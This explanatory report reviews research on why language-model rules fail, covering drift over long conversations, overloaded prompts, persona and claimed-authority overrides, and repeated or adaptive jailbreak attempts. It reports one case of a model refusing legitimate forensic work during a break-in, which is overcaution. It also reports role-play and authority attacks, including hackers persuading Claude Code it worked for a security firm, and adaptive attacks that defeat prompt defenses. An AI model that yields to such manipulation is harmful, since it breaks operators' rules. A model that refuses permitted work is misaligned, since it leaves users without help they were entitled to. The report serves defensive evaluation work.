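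The trials had three arms. The first used the plain conversation. The second added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, totaling about 10,000 tokens. The third added descriptions of similar length with neutral content, to separate the effect of length from the effect of subject matter, but it included only two models.

The most quoted result comes from Mistral Large 3 in the plain conversation, where nobody tried to make it fail. It followed the rule against bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included the incident number every time, so a monitor that checked only for that number would have reported perfect compliance.

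Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay while requirements persist, but in his detailed results only some prohibitions weakened, and not in every model. He recorded compliance rule by rule for only four of the 12 models. In Mistral, compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell, from 100% to 53%, while the other three prohibitions stayed at 87% or above. In Qwen 3.5, compliance with the bullet-point rule fell from 60% to 10% and the other prohibitions held at 90% or more, but the model met the requirement to end every response with "[AUDIT-OK]" in fewer than half of the trials at every depth. Nemotron's compliance with the bullet-point rule rose and fell without a steady trend. Gemma 4 31B had only two breaches in 363 trials, and Gamage does not know why it had so few.

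The argument also relies heavily on the bullet-point rule, which is an odd example of a prohibition. The rule in the policy file was to use numbered lists only and never bullet points, so it was partly a requirement. And the final request was for a timeline and a list of affected components, which strongly encourages bullet points.

Gamage reports how often each of the 12 models broke at least one rule of either kind in its final summary. In the plain conversation, this rate was higher at turn 25 than at turn 5 for seven models, lower for three and unchanged for two. For example, Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 3% to 47%, while GPT-4o-mini broke a rule in every trial from the start.

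#### Safe turn depth

To turn these results into a limit that a team can use, Gamage defines a safe turn depth: the point at which compliance with a given rule crosses 50%. If $t_k$ is the last tested depth with compliance above 50% and $t_{k+1}$ the next one, and $R$ is the compliance rate, then

$$\text{STD} = t_k + \frac{R(t_k) - 0.5}{R(t_k) - R(t_{k+1})}\,(t_{k+1} - t_k)$$

Mistral obeyed the bullet-point rule in 53.3% of trials at turn 10 and 36.7% at turn 13, which gives a safe turn depth of 10.6. Qwen's safe turn depth is 7.1. These estimates are rough because there were only 30 trials at each depth, and the 95% interval for Mistral's safe turn depth is 5.0 to 16.7.

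"Safe turn depth" is a poor name, because at that depth the model breaks the rule half the time. A shop that could tolerate one forbidden promise in 1,000 conversations would need a far stricter threshold, and far more than 30 trials to find it. The depth also depends on what else is in the context. Gamage says he calculated it from the arm with the extra tools, but Qwen's depth of 7.1 matches only the plain conversation. With the extra tools, Qwen obeyed the bullet-point rule in 10% of trials at turn 5, so it had no safe depth in the tested range.

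Gamage also found that the number of tokens in the context predicted failures much better than the number of turns, and suggested converting the depth into a token budget, about 15,000 tokens for Mistral. A customer who pastes a long email chain into the chat could use that up in one message.

### Reciting a rule and breaking it

The case of Yue's agent doesn't show whether the model still had the rule when it acted. Zhu and Yuan (2026) found a way to check this in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*. At a given point in a conversation, they split it into two copies. They asked the next ordinary question in one and asked the model to restate the rule in the other, so the reminder couldn't influence the answer to the ordinary question.

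They tested seven models from 2026 on 125 cases each, with a single rule per conversation, and found 79 failures. In 70 of them, the model could state the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures, but the other models could also state the rule in 27 of their 32 failures. One model, for instance, would acknowledge a required format and then add a preface that broke it.

Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, found something similar in scheduling and seating puzzles. Software kept a running list of everything the model had agreed to, such as that Bob is not free on Tuesday, and a logic solver checked both the list and the answer. With the strongest method, which told the model what the solver had found wrong and let it try again, 98 to 100% of the remaining errors were answers that violated a consistent list. GPT-oss-120B's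 accuracy fell from 93% at turn 1 to 40% at turn 10, but much of that drop reflects harder puzzles, because every turn added new constraints.

When a practitioner asks the assistant "What are your rules about refunds?" and gets a correct answer, they learn that the rule is in the context, but not much about whether the assistant will follow it.

### Many rules at once

Adding more rules to a prompt can weaken them, just as a longer conversation can. Mu and colleagues had already found that early-2025 models failed when a prompt held up to 20 simple rules. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five newer models for a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules, such as words to include or avoid and an exact closing sentence. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40, and 0% with 80. None of the five models followed all 80 rules in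 more than 2% of essays.

Some of this drop is expected, since each added rule is another chance to slip and one slip spoils an essay. But if Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably with 40 rules as it did with 10, about $0.94^4 \approx 78\%$ of its essays would have been perfect. That share should have been even higher, because the added rules were mostly easier than the original ones. Adding rules therefore made the model less reliable on each one.

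These were single responses, so a shop can have this problem in its first reply. A practitioner who responds to every incident by adding another line to the prompt may be weakening the lines already there. But most prompts do not apply 160 rules to the same sentence. A rule about refunds and a rule about delivery times rarely matter in the same reply, and leaving one required word out of an essay is a much smaller failure than promising a refund.

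### Does diluted attention explain it?

The usual explanation for drift is dilution of attention. A language model builds each new token from a weighted mix of information about all the earlier ones. These weights, called attention, add up to 1 within each of the model's many attention heads, so a system prompt has to share them with everything that follows. If $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight that token $i$ receives when the model is producing the next token after position $t$, the share of a system prompt of $s$ tokens is

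$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{s} \alpha_{t,i}$$

If a model spread its attention evenly across all tokens, a 200-token system prompt would get 20% of it in a 1,000-token conversation and 2% in a 10,000-token one.

Li and colleagues measured this share in LLaMA2-7B, a smaller relative of the model in which they had measured drift. In the attention head they present, the share stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If attention had been spread evenly, the share would have declined smoothly, so length alone does not explain the pattern. The researchers describe the finding as "merely the co-occurrence" of drift and declining attention. Their split-softmax technique, which increases the model's attention to the system prompt while it writes, provides somewhat better evidence. It gave a better balance between following the prompt and doing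 well on other tasks than two other methods did. Because the technique changes attention directly, its success suggests that attention matters, though increasing attention to a rule might also help if the rule had weakened for some other reason.

Gamage used commercial interfaces that do not reveal attention, and he calls the mechanism a hypothesis. His evidence for it is mixed. The length of the extra tool descriptions accounted for only 38% of the harm they did in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B. Their content accounted for the rest. Mistral, the model behind the headline result, followed the bullet-point rule at turn 16 more often with the extra 10,000 tokens (43%) than without them (33%). That difference may be chance, but a strong effect of length should have made Mistral follow the rule less often.

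Another explanation is that models imitate their own earlier replies. Each reply that contains the incident number gives the model an example to follow in the next. Leaving out bullet points creates no such visible example, while a single slip puts bullet points into the context, where the model may copy them. This would explain why requirements last longer than prohibitions, but Gamage accepts that his experiment cannot separate the two effects. He suggests rerunning the late turns with a history that contains no slips.

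Models also break rules they can still restate. When Zhu and Yuan tested numerical rules after 50 turns, models could restate the rule every time but still broke it in five of 24 cases. If the models had simply lost track of the rule, they should have struggled to restate it, although a question about the rule may direct attention back to it in a way that an ordinary question does not. But all five failures involved counting something within the response. A model that can restate a rule to write exactly 40 words but writes 46 has probably miscounted, and more attention to the rule would not necessarily help.

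### Evidence that drift levels off

If drift kept growing, every long conversation would eventually lose its rules. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it reaches a stable level instead. Three open models mostly played customers with a fixed goal, in simulated conversations of up to 10 turns with a shop or an airline. At each turn $t$, the researchers calculated the divergence $D_t$ between the model's probabilities for the next tokens and those of GPT-4.1, which they treated as a model that stays on task. They then fitted

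$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t$$

A negative $b$ means that a large divergence tends to shrink at the next turn, and divergence stops changing, on average, when it reaches $-a/b$. For LLaMA 3.1 8B this level was 20.4, or 17.6 when the researchers restated the goal at turns 4 and 7.

This is weaker support than it sounds, because a short series that wanders at random also tends to produce a negative $b$, and ten turns are very few. Divergence from GPT-4.1 also doesn't necessarily mean breaking a rule, since a model can word things quite differently and still comply. Divergence can also stabilize at a high level. In a separate task with explicit formatting rules, the two LLaMA models settled at divergences of about 15 and 17.5, compared with 0.7 for GPT-4.1 itself.

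Zhu and Yuan provide better evidence, since they measured compliance directly and in newer models. The average share of answers that both followed the rule and completed the task was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12, with little change in between. DeepSeek-v4-Flash made no errors, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 64% to 54%. They then tested the other six models in longer conversations with the harder kinds of rule, and found compliance of 94.4% at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. Each of these depths had 72 cases, so the drop between turns 30 and 50 amounts to four cases.

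Rules held up much better in this test than in *SEQUOR*, where the average model lost 26 points over 50 turns with one rule. The choice of models probably explains much of the gap, because Canaverde and colleagues tested mostly small or older open models, while Zhu and Yuan tested mostly leading ones from the spring of 2026. The rules also differed. A current model may well keep following one clear rule for dozens of turns, and it is reasonable for a practitioner to expect this. But the choice of model matters a great deal, and a newer or more expensive one is not always better. In Zhu and Yuan's test, GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than GPT-5.4. None of these studies covers models from the autumn of 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

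### Repeating the rule

The obvious remedy for a rule that weakens as the conversation moves on is to repeat it. The shop's software could add "never promise a refund" to the context before every reply, which would take a few extra tokens each time. It could do the same after each compaction, which would also have restored Yue's lost instruction.

Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions before the safe turn depth and writes that this restores compliance, but none of his three experimental arms tested it. Dongre and colleagues did test reminders, which lowered divergence by up to 30% in one model, although in some cases it rose again afterwards. Zhu and Yuan found that placing the rule in front of each request recovered 62% of the lost compliance and used 13% more tokens. When they restated the rule after a failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered fully in 53% of cases and not at all in 19%.

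Repeating a rule seems to help least when the model already knows the rule but breaks it. Kawada gave four models a running list of their commitments at every turn, without checking their answers. Two did significantly worse with the list than without it. Checking each answer and sending errors back for another attempt improved accuracy in all four, by 1.8 to 15 percentage points over the best alternative.

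A repeated rule can also be out of date. Zhu and Yuan had users change a rule partway through a conversation while the software kept repeating the old version, and the models enforced the old rule in 74% of cases. The rate dropped to zero once the software updated its record. This hardly matters for a fixed policy like the shop's, but Yue's rule was supposed to end when she gave her approval. An agent that received "don't act until I tell you to" before every step might never do the job. In a case like hers, it would be better for the software to withhold permission to delete until she had approved the list.

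### From style rules to safety rules

Nearly all of these results concern style and format. Gamage argues that they carry over to security, because "never use bullet points" and "never disclose internal service hostnames" are both text in the context that suppresses something the model would otherwise do. He says it is untested whether the rates match, and names this as the next experiment.

Different rules probably weaken at different rates. Model providers train their models to protect private data and refuse harmful requests, so training reinforces a system prompt that forbids leaking passwords. No such training reinforces a rule against bullet points. A refund rule falls in between, because a provider has no reason to train against refunds, but a model may have learned to be careful about promises in general.

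The studies also put their rules in different places. Canaverde and colleagues put theirs in the user's messages, and Gamage put his in a file the agent opened with a tool. Tool results rank lowest in the instruction hierarchy, although in Gamage's test the user had told the agent to acknowledge the policy. System prompts rank higher, and rules there may hold better, but Eliav found no general advantage. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message improved compliance in two models, reduced it in two others and made no clear difference in Claude Sonnet 5. Li and colleagues put their rules in system prompts, but they tested models from 2023.

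*SEQUOR* also excludes rules like the shop's by design. Canaverde and colleagues kept a rule only if models broke it in at least 70% of replies without being told about it. "Don't use any pronouns" qualifies because almost every normal reply contains one, but "Never promise a refund" would not, because most replies don't promise one anyway. A rule that a model could easily break in every sentence will probably be broken more often than one that matters only when a customer asks for money back. The shop should therefore expect far fewer breaches per conversation than these benchmarks found, but it can't infer much from them about conversations in which a customer asks for a refund and then asks again twenty messages later.

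## How assigned roles and claimed authority displace rules

The shop's refund rule can also fail in the first few messages, before a long conversation has weakened it. A customer might ask the assistant to play a character, or say that the manager has already approved the refund. In a persona override, the model breaks a rule because it has taken on a role in which the rule seems not to apply. This happens in three ways: the user gives the model a role, the user claims a role or a permission, or the model drifts out of its intended character without being asked.

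If a customer asks the assistant to talk like a generous pirate, the refund rule competes with the model's training to stay in character. The instruction hierarchy allows the request because it doesn't contradict the rule. But when the customer mentions the broken kettle a few messages later, a promise of a refund is a likely reply because a generous pirate would make one, even though the customer never asked the model to ignore anything.

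If the customer claims to be the store manager, the rule conflicts with the model's training to serve the user's apparent purpose. Most written rules have unwritten exceptions, and a good assistant is expected to work them out. The claim seems to establish such an exception, since a manager probably can approve refunds. But the model has only the claim to go on, and a false claim can read exactly like a true one.

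When a model drifts out of its assistant role without being told to, the tone of the conversation can outweigh the rule. Language models learn from text by many kinds of people before their developers train them to act as assistants. If a customer is upset and confiding, the model may reply as a close friend would and leave out the shop's policy.

Real cases can combine an assigned role with claimed authority. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) recounts that state-sponsored hackers convinced Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that it was an employee of a legitimate security firm, a role that came with permission to break into systems.

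### Roles that users assign

Role-play is a normal use of language models, so developers can't simply train it away. According to Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, role-play and storytelling make up over half of the use of open models on OpenRouter, a service that offers hundreds of models. They also describe a real case like Wallace and colleagues' example of a car sold for a dollar. In 2023, a Chevrolet dealership's sales chatbot accepted an instruction to agree with everything the customer said, then agreed to sell a new Tahoe for one dollar.

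*A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin et al., 2025) is the largest study of such weaknesses in published assistants. It examined 14,904 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people configure and publish in OpenAI's store, for seven kinds of threat. The assistants were most often vulnerable to role-play attacks (96.51%), followed by leaks of the system prompt (92.20%) and requests to write phishing messages (91.22%).

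These percentages count assistants, not conversations, so they don't mean that 96% of role-play attempts succeed. The ranking also mixes a method of attack, role-play, with results that an attacker could use role-play to get, such as a leaked prompt or a phishing message. The 14,904 assistants are not independent tests, since they all run on OpenAI's models. Ogundoyin and colleagues found that those models have weaknesses that custom GPTs often inherit or amplify. The study is good evidence that writing a system prompt rarely removed those weaknesses, at least in 2025.

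*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on 1,100 pairs of a role and a harmful question, taken from an existing collection. Each role was meant to make the model more willing to answer. The models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of the questions without the role, and to between 65.3% and 88.5% with it.

That effect is enormous, but the setup differs from the shop's. Lu and colleagues put the role in the system prompt, the highest rank available to them, and it competed with safety training rather than a written rule. A customer's role-play request ranks below the shop's refund rule, so a model with good hierarchy training may keep the rule while playing the pirate. But the refund rule has little safety training behind it.

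### How assigned personas fade

A role is an instruction, and it weakens over a conversation much as other instructions do. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models playing eight fictional characters, including the office manager Michael Scott and the murderous computer HAL 9000. Each conversation ran for more than 100 rounds. In some, the user interviewed the character, and in others, the user asked for ordinary things such as recipes and travel plans. The researchers then cut each conversation off at ten points and asked the same test questions at each.

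The characters faded in both types of conversation, and faster when the user had ordinary tasks. The models' answers grew more like those of the same model with no persona, rather than becoming erratic, and by the end 41% fewer word patterns distinguished the two. All the conversations fit well within the models' contexts, so lost text doesn't explain the fading. Larger models held their characters better, but even Gemini 2.5 Flash lost some of its character.

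The models also followed precise instructions, such as using at least four different conjunctions, less accurately with a persona than without one. A second test, of general instructions, showed a similar gap that narrowed as the models drifted out of character, but it relied on a judge model that agreed with a human rater little more often than expected by chance.

At the start of a conversation, models with a persona answered more unsafe questions than models without one, and they also refused more harmless ones. They refused more of the unsafe questions as the conversation went on, until they were about as safe as the model without a persona. The early gap in safety may be somewhat overstated, because the judge counted only explicit refusals. For example, when someone asked a model playing Michael Scott how to shoot a politician, it replied with a harmless joke about exposing the politician's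 failings, which counts as answering an unsafe question under the judge's rules.

Fading can therefore help or hurt a guardrail. Luz de Araujo and colleagues give the example of a tutor that is supposed to ask students questions instead of giving them answers. If the tutor's character fades, the rule fades too. If a customer has asked a shop's assistant to be a generous pirate, fading helps the shop, although the customer can ask for the pirate again.

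#### Keeping a model in character

Teams that want a persona to last can repeat it. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) compared ways of doing this in four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models played students with ADHD telling a friend about their school day. In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, judge models rated 18 symptoms after every four turns. The researchers counted it as drift when the ratings moved away from the intended character.

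Repeating the full persona reduced drift by 35 to 38% compared with doing nothing, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22 to 27%. Sending either one only when the ratings showed drift worked no better than sending it on a fixed schedule. No method eliminated drift, but having a separate model read the latest ratings and write a short correction for the specific behavior that had drifted reduced it by 87%, far more than the other methods.

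The 87% probably overstates how well the method works. The model that wrote the corrections saw scores on the same 18 symptoms that the judges used to measure success, so it could target them directly. Leins and colleagues call the evidence exploratory, and they tested these corrections only in conversations where drift triggered them. Still, the result agrees with Kawada's finding that models improved more when told which answer was wrong than when shown their commitments again. If the shop's assistant has started to hint at refunds, a note about those hints may help more than another copy of the whole prompt.

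The models received the corrections as user messages labeled as coming from the system. That was harmless in a simulation, but the shop should send its reminders in the real system role, because a customer can type the same label.

### Claimed authority

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether formal roles or social rank influence models more. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were given ordinary writing tasks with two conflicting instructions, one in the system prompt and one in the user's message, such as to write at least ten sentences and to write fewer than five. Depending on the model, the system prompt's instruction was followed in an average of only 9.6% to 45.8% of answers, though the models usually followed the same instructions when there was no conflict.

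Three of the models then received both instructions in a single user message, with a source for each. The sources were a CEO and an intern, a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority of experts. If $R_1$ is the share of answers that satisfied only the instruction with the higher rank, and $R_2$ the share that satisfied only the other, the score is

$$\text{PAR} = \frac{R_1}{R_1 + R_2}$$

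| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Every model scored higher with social cues than with the system prompt, and Geng and colleagues conclude that social hierarchies have the stronger influence. They suggest that models learn these hierarchies from vast amounts of ordinary text but learn the distinction between system and user only in later training.

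A model that ignored rank, however, would score about 50%, because each instruction had the higher rank equally often. Against that baseline, GPT-4o-mini clearly favored the CEO, Qwen barely did, and Claude sided with the intern about twice as often as with the CEO. Only the majority of experts swayed all three. The models scored low in the first column because they preferred the user's instruction to the system's, so much of the contrast comes from the weakness of the system prompt rather than the strength of authority.

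The experiment also never tested a claim of authority against a rule in the system prompt, as when a customer tells the shop's assistant that he is the manager. Its results make such a breach more plausible but don't measure how often it would occur. The models are also old, and training like that of Guo and colleagues has since made system prompts much stronger. That training may not have made models less responsive to a confident claim of rank, since such a claim may not look like a conflict with the system prompt.

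Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, looked for the cause inside one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Using 120,000 prompts of the same kind, Zeng estimated how strongly each instruction pushed the model toward or away from the first token of its answer. The two instructions pushed in opposite directions in 26% of conflicts between system and user, but in only 16% of conflicts between a majority and a minority. When they did, the system's instruction won 11% of the time and the majority's won 72% of the time. The model seems to have registered conflicts with the system prompt more often, yet it usually failed to favor the system's instruction. This evidence is only suggestive, because the first token of an answer reveals little about how many sentences will follow.

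In August 2026, the security research group Cisco Talos reported, based on real attackers' AI logs, that simply claiming to have permission was often enough to make a model comply. It did not give a rate.

### Sliding out of character

Lu and colleagues also studied models that changed character without a request to do so. They had each model play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They then subtracted the average for the characters from the average for the model's normal behavior:

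$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{characters}}$$

This difference $v$ is the Assistant Axis. The further an answer's activations lie along it, the more the model behaves as it usually does.

Next, the researchers had other models play users in four kinds of conversation of up to 15 turns. In coding and writing, the tested models stayed close to their normal character. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they moved well away from it, even though nobody had asked for a role or tried to cause harm. In one simulated conversation with a user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts.

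This slide and instruction drift have different causes. The content of the user's latest message predicted much of the model's position on the axis (an $R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 would be perfect prediction), but very little of how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A change of topic could also bring the model back. After a series of practical questions, a model that had been playing a dealer in inside information returned to its normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. The length of a conversation therefore matters less here than how emotional it is, although a longer conversation gives the user more time to become emotional.

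Being far from the usual character does not always lead to harm. In Qwen 3 32B, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. Answers close to the Assistant's end of the axis were very rarely harmful.

As a remedy, Lu and colleagues tried to hold the activations in place while the model was writing. If $h$ is the model's activation at some layer and $\tau$ the lowest value allowed along the axis, they replaced $h$ with

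$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

The formula changes nothing while the activation is above $\tau$. If the activation falls below $\tau$, the formula adds just enough of $v$ to bring it back up to $\tau$. This method cut harmful answers to the role-play attacks by nearly 60% without reducing scores on four tests of ability. Given how often those attacks had worked, at least a quarter would still succeed. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model from a provider can't use it.

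The three models in these experiments are well behind current ones, and they had no system prompt in the conversations that drifted, so the results can't be used to estimate how often a written rule fails. They do suggest that companion apps and bereavement services are most at risk, because their users have the kinds of conversation that moved the models furthest out of character. A shop's customers mainly ask short practical questions, which kept the models in character, and testers who send a hundred questions like that won't reproduce the drift.

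### A novelist, a nurse and a shop that contradicts itself

A role can change a model's answers without being a persona override. When a novelist asks for a villain's voice, whether the answer breaks a rule depends on what the rule forbids. Some rules forbid an act, such as promising a refund, and a shopkeeper in a story who promises one has not promised it to any real customer. Other rules forbid releasing information, such as a customer's address, which is disclosed even if a fictional character says it. To be useful to novelists without breaking the rules about information, a model has to allow such acts in fiction but still withhold the information.

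The evidence shows some risk that models will drift from their usual character, and some that they will refuse fiction requests they should answer. In Lu and colleagues' study, requests for a particular author's voice were among the messages that caused drift, although writing conversations as a whole stayed within the normal range. In Luz de Araujo and colleagues' study, Gemma 3 27B, playing a witch, answered a question about staging a massacre for a television show when asked it first, but refused the same question after 102 rounds.

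The nurse's case is harder because her claim is true. Suppose a hospital's assistant may discuss maximum doses only with clinical staff, and a nurse says who she is and asks. If the assistant answers, it has followed the rule. If it gives the same answer to an impostor who wrote the same words, it has broken it. Let $q$ be the share of such claims that are false and $a$ the share of claims the model accepts. If it can't tell true claims from false ones, the proportion of its answers that go to impostors is

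$$\frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)a} = q$$

Suppose a model is told to help only nurses, and 1,000 users claim to be nurses, 50 of them falsely. If the model accepts every claim, it helps 950 nurses and breaks the rule 50 times. If it refuses half the users at random, it breaks the rule about 25 times and turns away about 475 nurses. Clues in the conversation can improve on this, since a nurse may ask questions that an impostor wouldn't think of, but a staff login verifies the claim directly.

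Refusing people who tell the truth does damage. Cisco Talos reports that in July 2026, the main cloud model used by the AI company Hugging Face refused to analyze forensic data during a break-in, which delayed the company's response. In Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Nick Biasini of Talos says models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who look for security flaws for a living. A provider that trained its models to disbelieve every claim would reduce persona overrides but lose many of those users.

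In the last case, the company's own system prompt creates the problem, even when users behave normally. Suppose the shop's prompt introduces the assistant as Max, who "always finds a way to make customers happy", and later forbids refund promises. Both lines come from the shop, so the instruction hierarchy ranks them equally and can't resolve a conflict between them. They are compatible, since Max can be kind without promising money, but the character makes a refund promise more likely in every conversation. This is still a persona override, but the operator supplies the role instead of the user. If the pattern in *Persistent Personas?* holds here, the conflict should be worst at the start of a conversation, when the character is strongest, so even a short test has a fair chance of finding it.

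Contradictory instructions don't always reduce compliance. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions in which one file required the agent to begin every function with a particular comment. In some sessions, a second file prohibited comments inside functions. McMillan found no detectable drop in compliance, and a statistical comparison favored no effect over an effect by at least ten to one. But the first file included a reason for its rule, an internal audit, the required comment was trivial and nobody had a motive to resist it, and neither file assigned the agent a character.

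The shop can avoid most of the conflict by writing the rule into the character, so that Max is generous with his time and always passes refund requests to a colleague. It should also keep the prohibition as a separate line, because a model that stops playing Max may also stop following a rule that exists only as one of his habits.

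## What determined users do to failure rates

After the shop's assistant refuses a request, the customer can ask again in the same words or different ones, and a system prompt can't limit how often. The refund rule therefore has two failure rates that are easy to confuse. The rate per attempt is the share of attempts that produce a forbidden promise. The rate per determined user is the share of those users who get such a promise at least once before they give up, and it can be many times higher.

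### From one attempt to many

Suppose that every attempt breaks the rule with the same probability $p$, and that no attempt affects another. The rule then survives $n$ attempts in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. As with the agents in EMA's survey, the chance of at least one breach is

$$P_n = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 1%, a user who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A user needs 69 attempts for a 50% chance and about 300 for a 95% chance.

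| Failure rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

As long as $np$ is small, $P_n$ is close to $np$, so cutting the failure rate per attempt to a tenth also cuts the share of users who see a failure to about a tenth. But if a user makes 1,000 attempts, halving the rate from 1% to 0.5% still leaves a 99% chance of at least one failure.

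The right value of $n$ depends on what the rule protects. If the system prompt contains a password, the first user to extract it can pass it on, so the shop should count attempts across all users. Each refund promise to a customer is a separate loss, so for refunds the shop should count attempts per user.

### Why real attempts are not independent

Repeating the same message helps users less than the formula predicts. The software picks tokens partly at random, so a second try may get a different reply, but some messages are much more likely to work than others. Suppose 100 users each send their own message 100 times, and one of the messages always works while the other 99 never do. The failure rate on the first attempt is 1%, and after 100 attempts each, still only 1% of users have succeeded, whereas the formula predicts 63%. More generally, because $(1-p)^n$ is convex in $p$, any variation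 in $p$ between users brings the share of users who succeed below the value that the formula gives for the average $p$.

Adaptation pushes the result up. An adaptive attacker changes approach after each refusal, and each refusal may show which approaches are hopeless. If $p_i$ is the chance of success on attempt $i$ after all the earlier ones have failed, the formula becomes

$$P_n = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

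Suppose a user's first attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting past the guardrail, and the chance rises by 0.1 percentage points with every refusal because the user learns from it. Over 100 attempts, this user has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 9.5% for one who learns nothing. Users can also learn from each other. Once somebody posts a message that works, the next person may have a very good chance of succeeding on the first attempt.

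To know how its rule holds up against determined users, a team therefore needs to measure how fast attackers learn, which requires a test with attackers who learn. It can't just compound the failure rate from a list of test prompts over repeated attempts.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A fixed test gives every model the same prewritten prompts. It is inexpensive and repeatable, so a team can use it to check whether an update has broken anything. But the prompts often come from attacks on older models, and developers may have trained newer models against them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, explains that two earlier models were expected to do worse on its fixed set of jailbreaks because attackers had written the prompts to get past earlier models.

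In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defenses had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used attacks that propose a prompt, score the result and revise the prompt, and these succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

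Three of the 12 defenses were prompt text. One marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay more attention to it, and another repeats the user's request after any untrusted material. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but an automated adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The third uses a prompt that software optimized to prevent harmful answers, and it failed against 98% of adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on the first defense and 178 on the second. These attacks were of the same types that worked on models without the defenses.

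The study shows that a defense can have a failure rate near zero on a fixed test and still fail almost completely against someone who adapts. Its percentages do not describe how often the shop's customers would succeed. An adaptive search tries each target many times, so 95% is not a rate per attempt. The researchers also deliberately gave their attackers large amounts of computing power, because they were testing whether a defense could be broken, not how much effort it took. And the first two defenses were meant to stop instructions hidden in outside content, whereas a customer who wants a refund types the request directly.

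### One model under both kinds of test

*IH-Challenge*, the OpenAI study that trained models on the instruction hierarchy, allows a closer comparison because it tested the same model with fixed prompts and with adaptive human testers. GPT-5-Mini, a small model from 2025, kept a password secret in 99% of cases in a fixed test based on an online game, but it followed its rules in only 63.8% of cases against the human testers.

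The testers were 127 remote workers in the United States with varied backgrounds, and a bachelor's degree was the highest qualification for about half of them. Guo and colleagues gave each worker ten assignments. In each, the worker tried to make one version of the model break one of 19 types of rule, such as never revealing a PIN or never using emoji, and could revise the attack after every reply. Workers who broke the same type of rule in the same version split a bounty, usually $510. They were probably more persistent than nearly all of a shop's customers, but they were not a team of security specialists with a large computing budget.

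The table gives results for the original model, the trained model, and the trained model with a monitor that checked its replies. The last column shows the formula's prediction based on the average number of attempts and the failure rate per attempt.

| Version | Assignments | Average attempts | Broken, per attempt | Broken, per assignment | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 33 | 1.5% | 36.2% | 39% |
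| After training | 265 | 52 | 0.4% | 11.7% | 19% |
| After training, with monitor | 268 | 43 | 0.2% | 7.1% | 8% |

The 99% and 63.8% figures have different units, so the gap between them doesn't show that human testers are far better at attacking than a fixed list is. Per attempt, GPT-5-Mini's rules held 98.5% of the time against the human testers, almost the same as in the fixed test. A rule that fails 1% of the time has a 28% chance of failing at least once in 33 independent attempts, so repetition alone could account for most of the gap. The rest may come from the testers' skill or from the other types of rule, since only some of the 19 involved a secret. A team that saw the 99% would have had roughly the right idea of how often a single message gets through, but it would have been badly wrong to read 99% as the share of determined users the rule would stop.

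The formula predicts too many breaches in all three rows, most clearly for the trained model. We would expect this if some assignments were much easier than others. We can't tell from the comparison how much the testers learned as they went, because the average rate per attempt already includes their later and presumably better attempts. Rounding also matters in the last row, where a rate between 0.15% and 0.25% would give a prediction between 6% and 10%.

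#### What training changed

Training raised the share of assignments in which the rule held from 63.8% to 88.2%, even though testers averaged 52 attempts against the trained model and 33 against the untrained one. It also raised average compliance across 16 benchmarks by ten points. With the monitor, 7.1% of assignments still ended in a breach, compared with 11.7% without it. That difference could be chance, since each group had fewer than 270 assignments.

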